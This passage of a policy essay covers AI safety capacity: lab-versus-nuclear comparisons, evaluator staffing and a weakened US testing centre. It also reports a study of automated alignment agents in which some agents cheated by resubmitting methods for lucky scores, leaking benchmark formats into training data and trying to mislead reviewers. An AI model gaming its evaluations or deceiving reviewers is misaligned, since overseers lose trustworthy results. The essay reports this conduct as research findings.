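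The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives outsiders more of the credit. Before the accident, protesters had learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants, and some later took government posts. On this account, the safety culture declined after Congress turned against it in the 1990s. If that is right, even safety engineering capacity that lasts past the first compliance deadline needs continuing outside pressure.

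### How frontier labs compare

The older cases suggest several conditions under which required work became more than paperwork. Frontier labs meet them only in part.

| Condition | Position of frontier labs |
|---|---|
| In-house experts have to work out what the rule requires | Largely true of safeguards, where the Code sets goals; less true of reports, where it sets contents and dates |
| Outsiders can punish or embarrass a firm for poor results | The AI Office can restrict a model and California has sued OpenAI, but Model Reports are confidential |
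| Specialists work with the people who design the product | OpenAI says its risk specialists now do; the laws leave this to managers |
| Inspectors have done the work themselves | The Code asks for research experience, but few people have it |
| One firm's accident is costly for the others | Partly: the AI Office questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's incidents, but labs don't insure each other |

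An INPO for AI would also have to manage competition between its members, which nuclear operators largely avoided. Utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without gaining a competitive advantage for their employer. A researcher from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn things that could help OpenAI compete. Independent evaluators are more practical, if they can find staff.

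### Competition for evaluators

The EU Code's outside testing and Illinois's yearly audits add to the demand for specialists, who are already scarce. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, which took just over half a person-year of work, gives a rough idea of the staff needed. Suppose five labs each released five models a year, and outside evaluators spent that much effort on each model. Spread evenly over the year, the work would occupy about 13 people. If half the releases came in the same eleven weeks, it would need about 30 at once. Neither number is large, but an evaluator that hired 30 experienced people from the labs' safety teams could seriously damage those teams' research.

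When a specialist leaves a lab for an auditor, the lab loses capacity, but her knowledge becomes useful to outsiders. The move is worthwhile only if the auditor can use what she knows. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but that the labs can limit these firms' access and dispense with their evaluations. These arrangements are voluntary, and an evaluator has a stronger position when a lab needs it to comply with the law, though the lab may still choose which evaluator to hire.

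Good testing methods are also scarce. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it.

The US government's AI safety capacity has weakened. The Associated Press reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has lost staff, but gives no number. In April 2026 a new director left within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on the safety of AI systems.

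CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That would pay for fewer than 25 research scientists at the salary The Future Society assumed, about €425,000, and leave nothing for computers. Anthropic moved six times as many engineers to security in one spring.

Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while supporters think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money. Even with a larger budget, CAISI would fall short on the fourth test if it did not share its results.

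### Automated safety researchers

AI agents may relieve the shortage. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, reported on agents that look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of other models. They built the agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten problems, including deception, flattery of the user, and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

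Four agents first surveyed the published research on a problem. Then five others worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

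A model that improved from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The program combined the shares closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, rather than the 60% an ordinary average would give, so the agents had to improve the model on every benchmark. The program also rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's general ability.

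The best-scoring methods improved on the original models on all ten problems, even on a benchmark the agents never saw. To compare these methods with human ideas, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. On the seven problems the researchers chose, the best automated method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

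This comparison favours the agents because they could learn from failed attempts and their result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, while the people could not test or revise their ideas. At about $4 an hour each in model fees, five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips used for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

A second experiment was closer to what a lab needs. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score on Petri to 65%. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the same ten problems.

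For well-understood failures like these, much of a lab's safety engineering capacity could soon consist of tools and compute. That capacity would survive a resignation better than a team does, and the lab could use it on each new model. But a manager could move the compute from safety agents to capability research in an afternoon, without anyone leaving or objecting. Anyone judging whether the capacity lasts would therefore need to check whether compute stays assigned to safety work, as well as whether staff stay.

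The agents also depended on earlier human research. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey in a trial on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once. The agents defended against disguised harmful requests by combining ordinary safety training with a technique from interpretability research that edits the internal direction behind a model's refusals. Yet giving the agents a specific human idea to start from did not improve their results. Current agents may not need a supervisor's suggestions, but they seem to need published research to draw on, and required testing adds little to that research.

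People still have to choose the benchmarks and check for cheating. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format into the training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the winning methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pursued reward more strongly could manipulate the evaluation.

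They also found that improving a model on only one benchmark did not improve it generally. A regulator who required a single published test would therefore risk getting models that pass it and little else, which is a new form of Edelman's problem. The agents also can't work on a failure that nobody has learned to measure. Finding such failures takes open-ended research by some of the same people whom labs, auditors and governments want for required evaluations.
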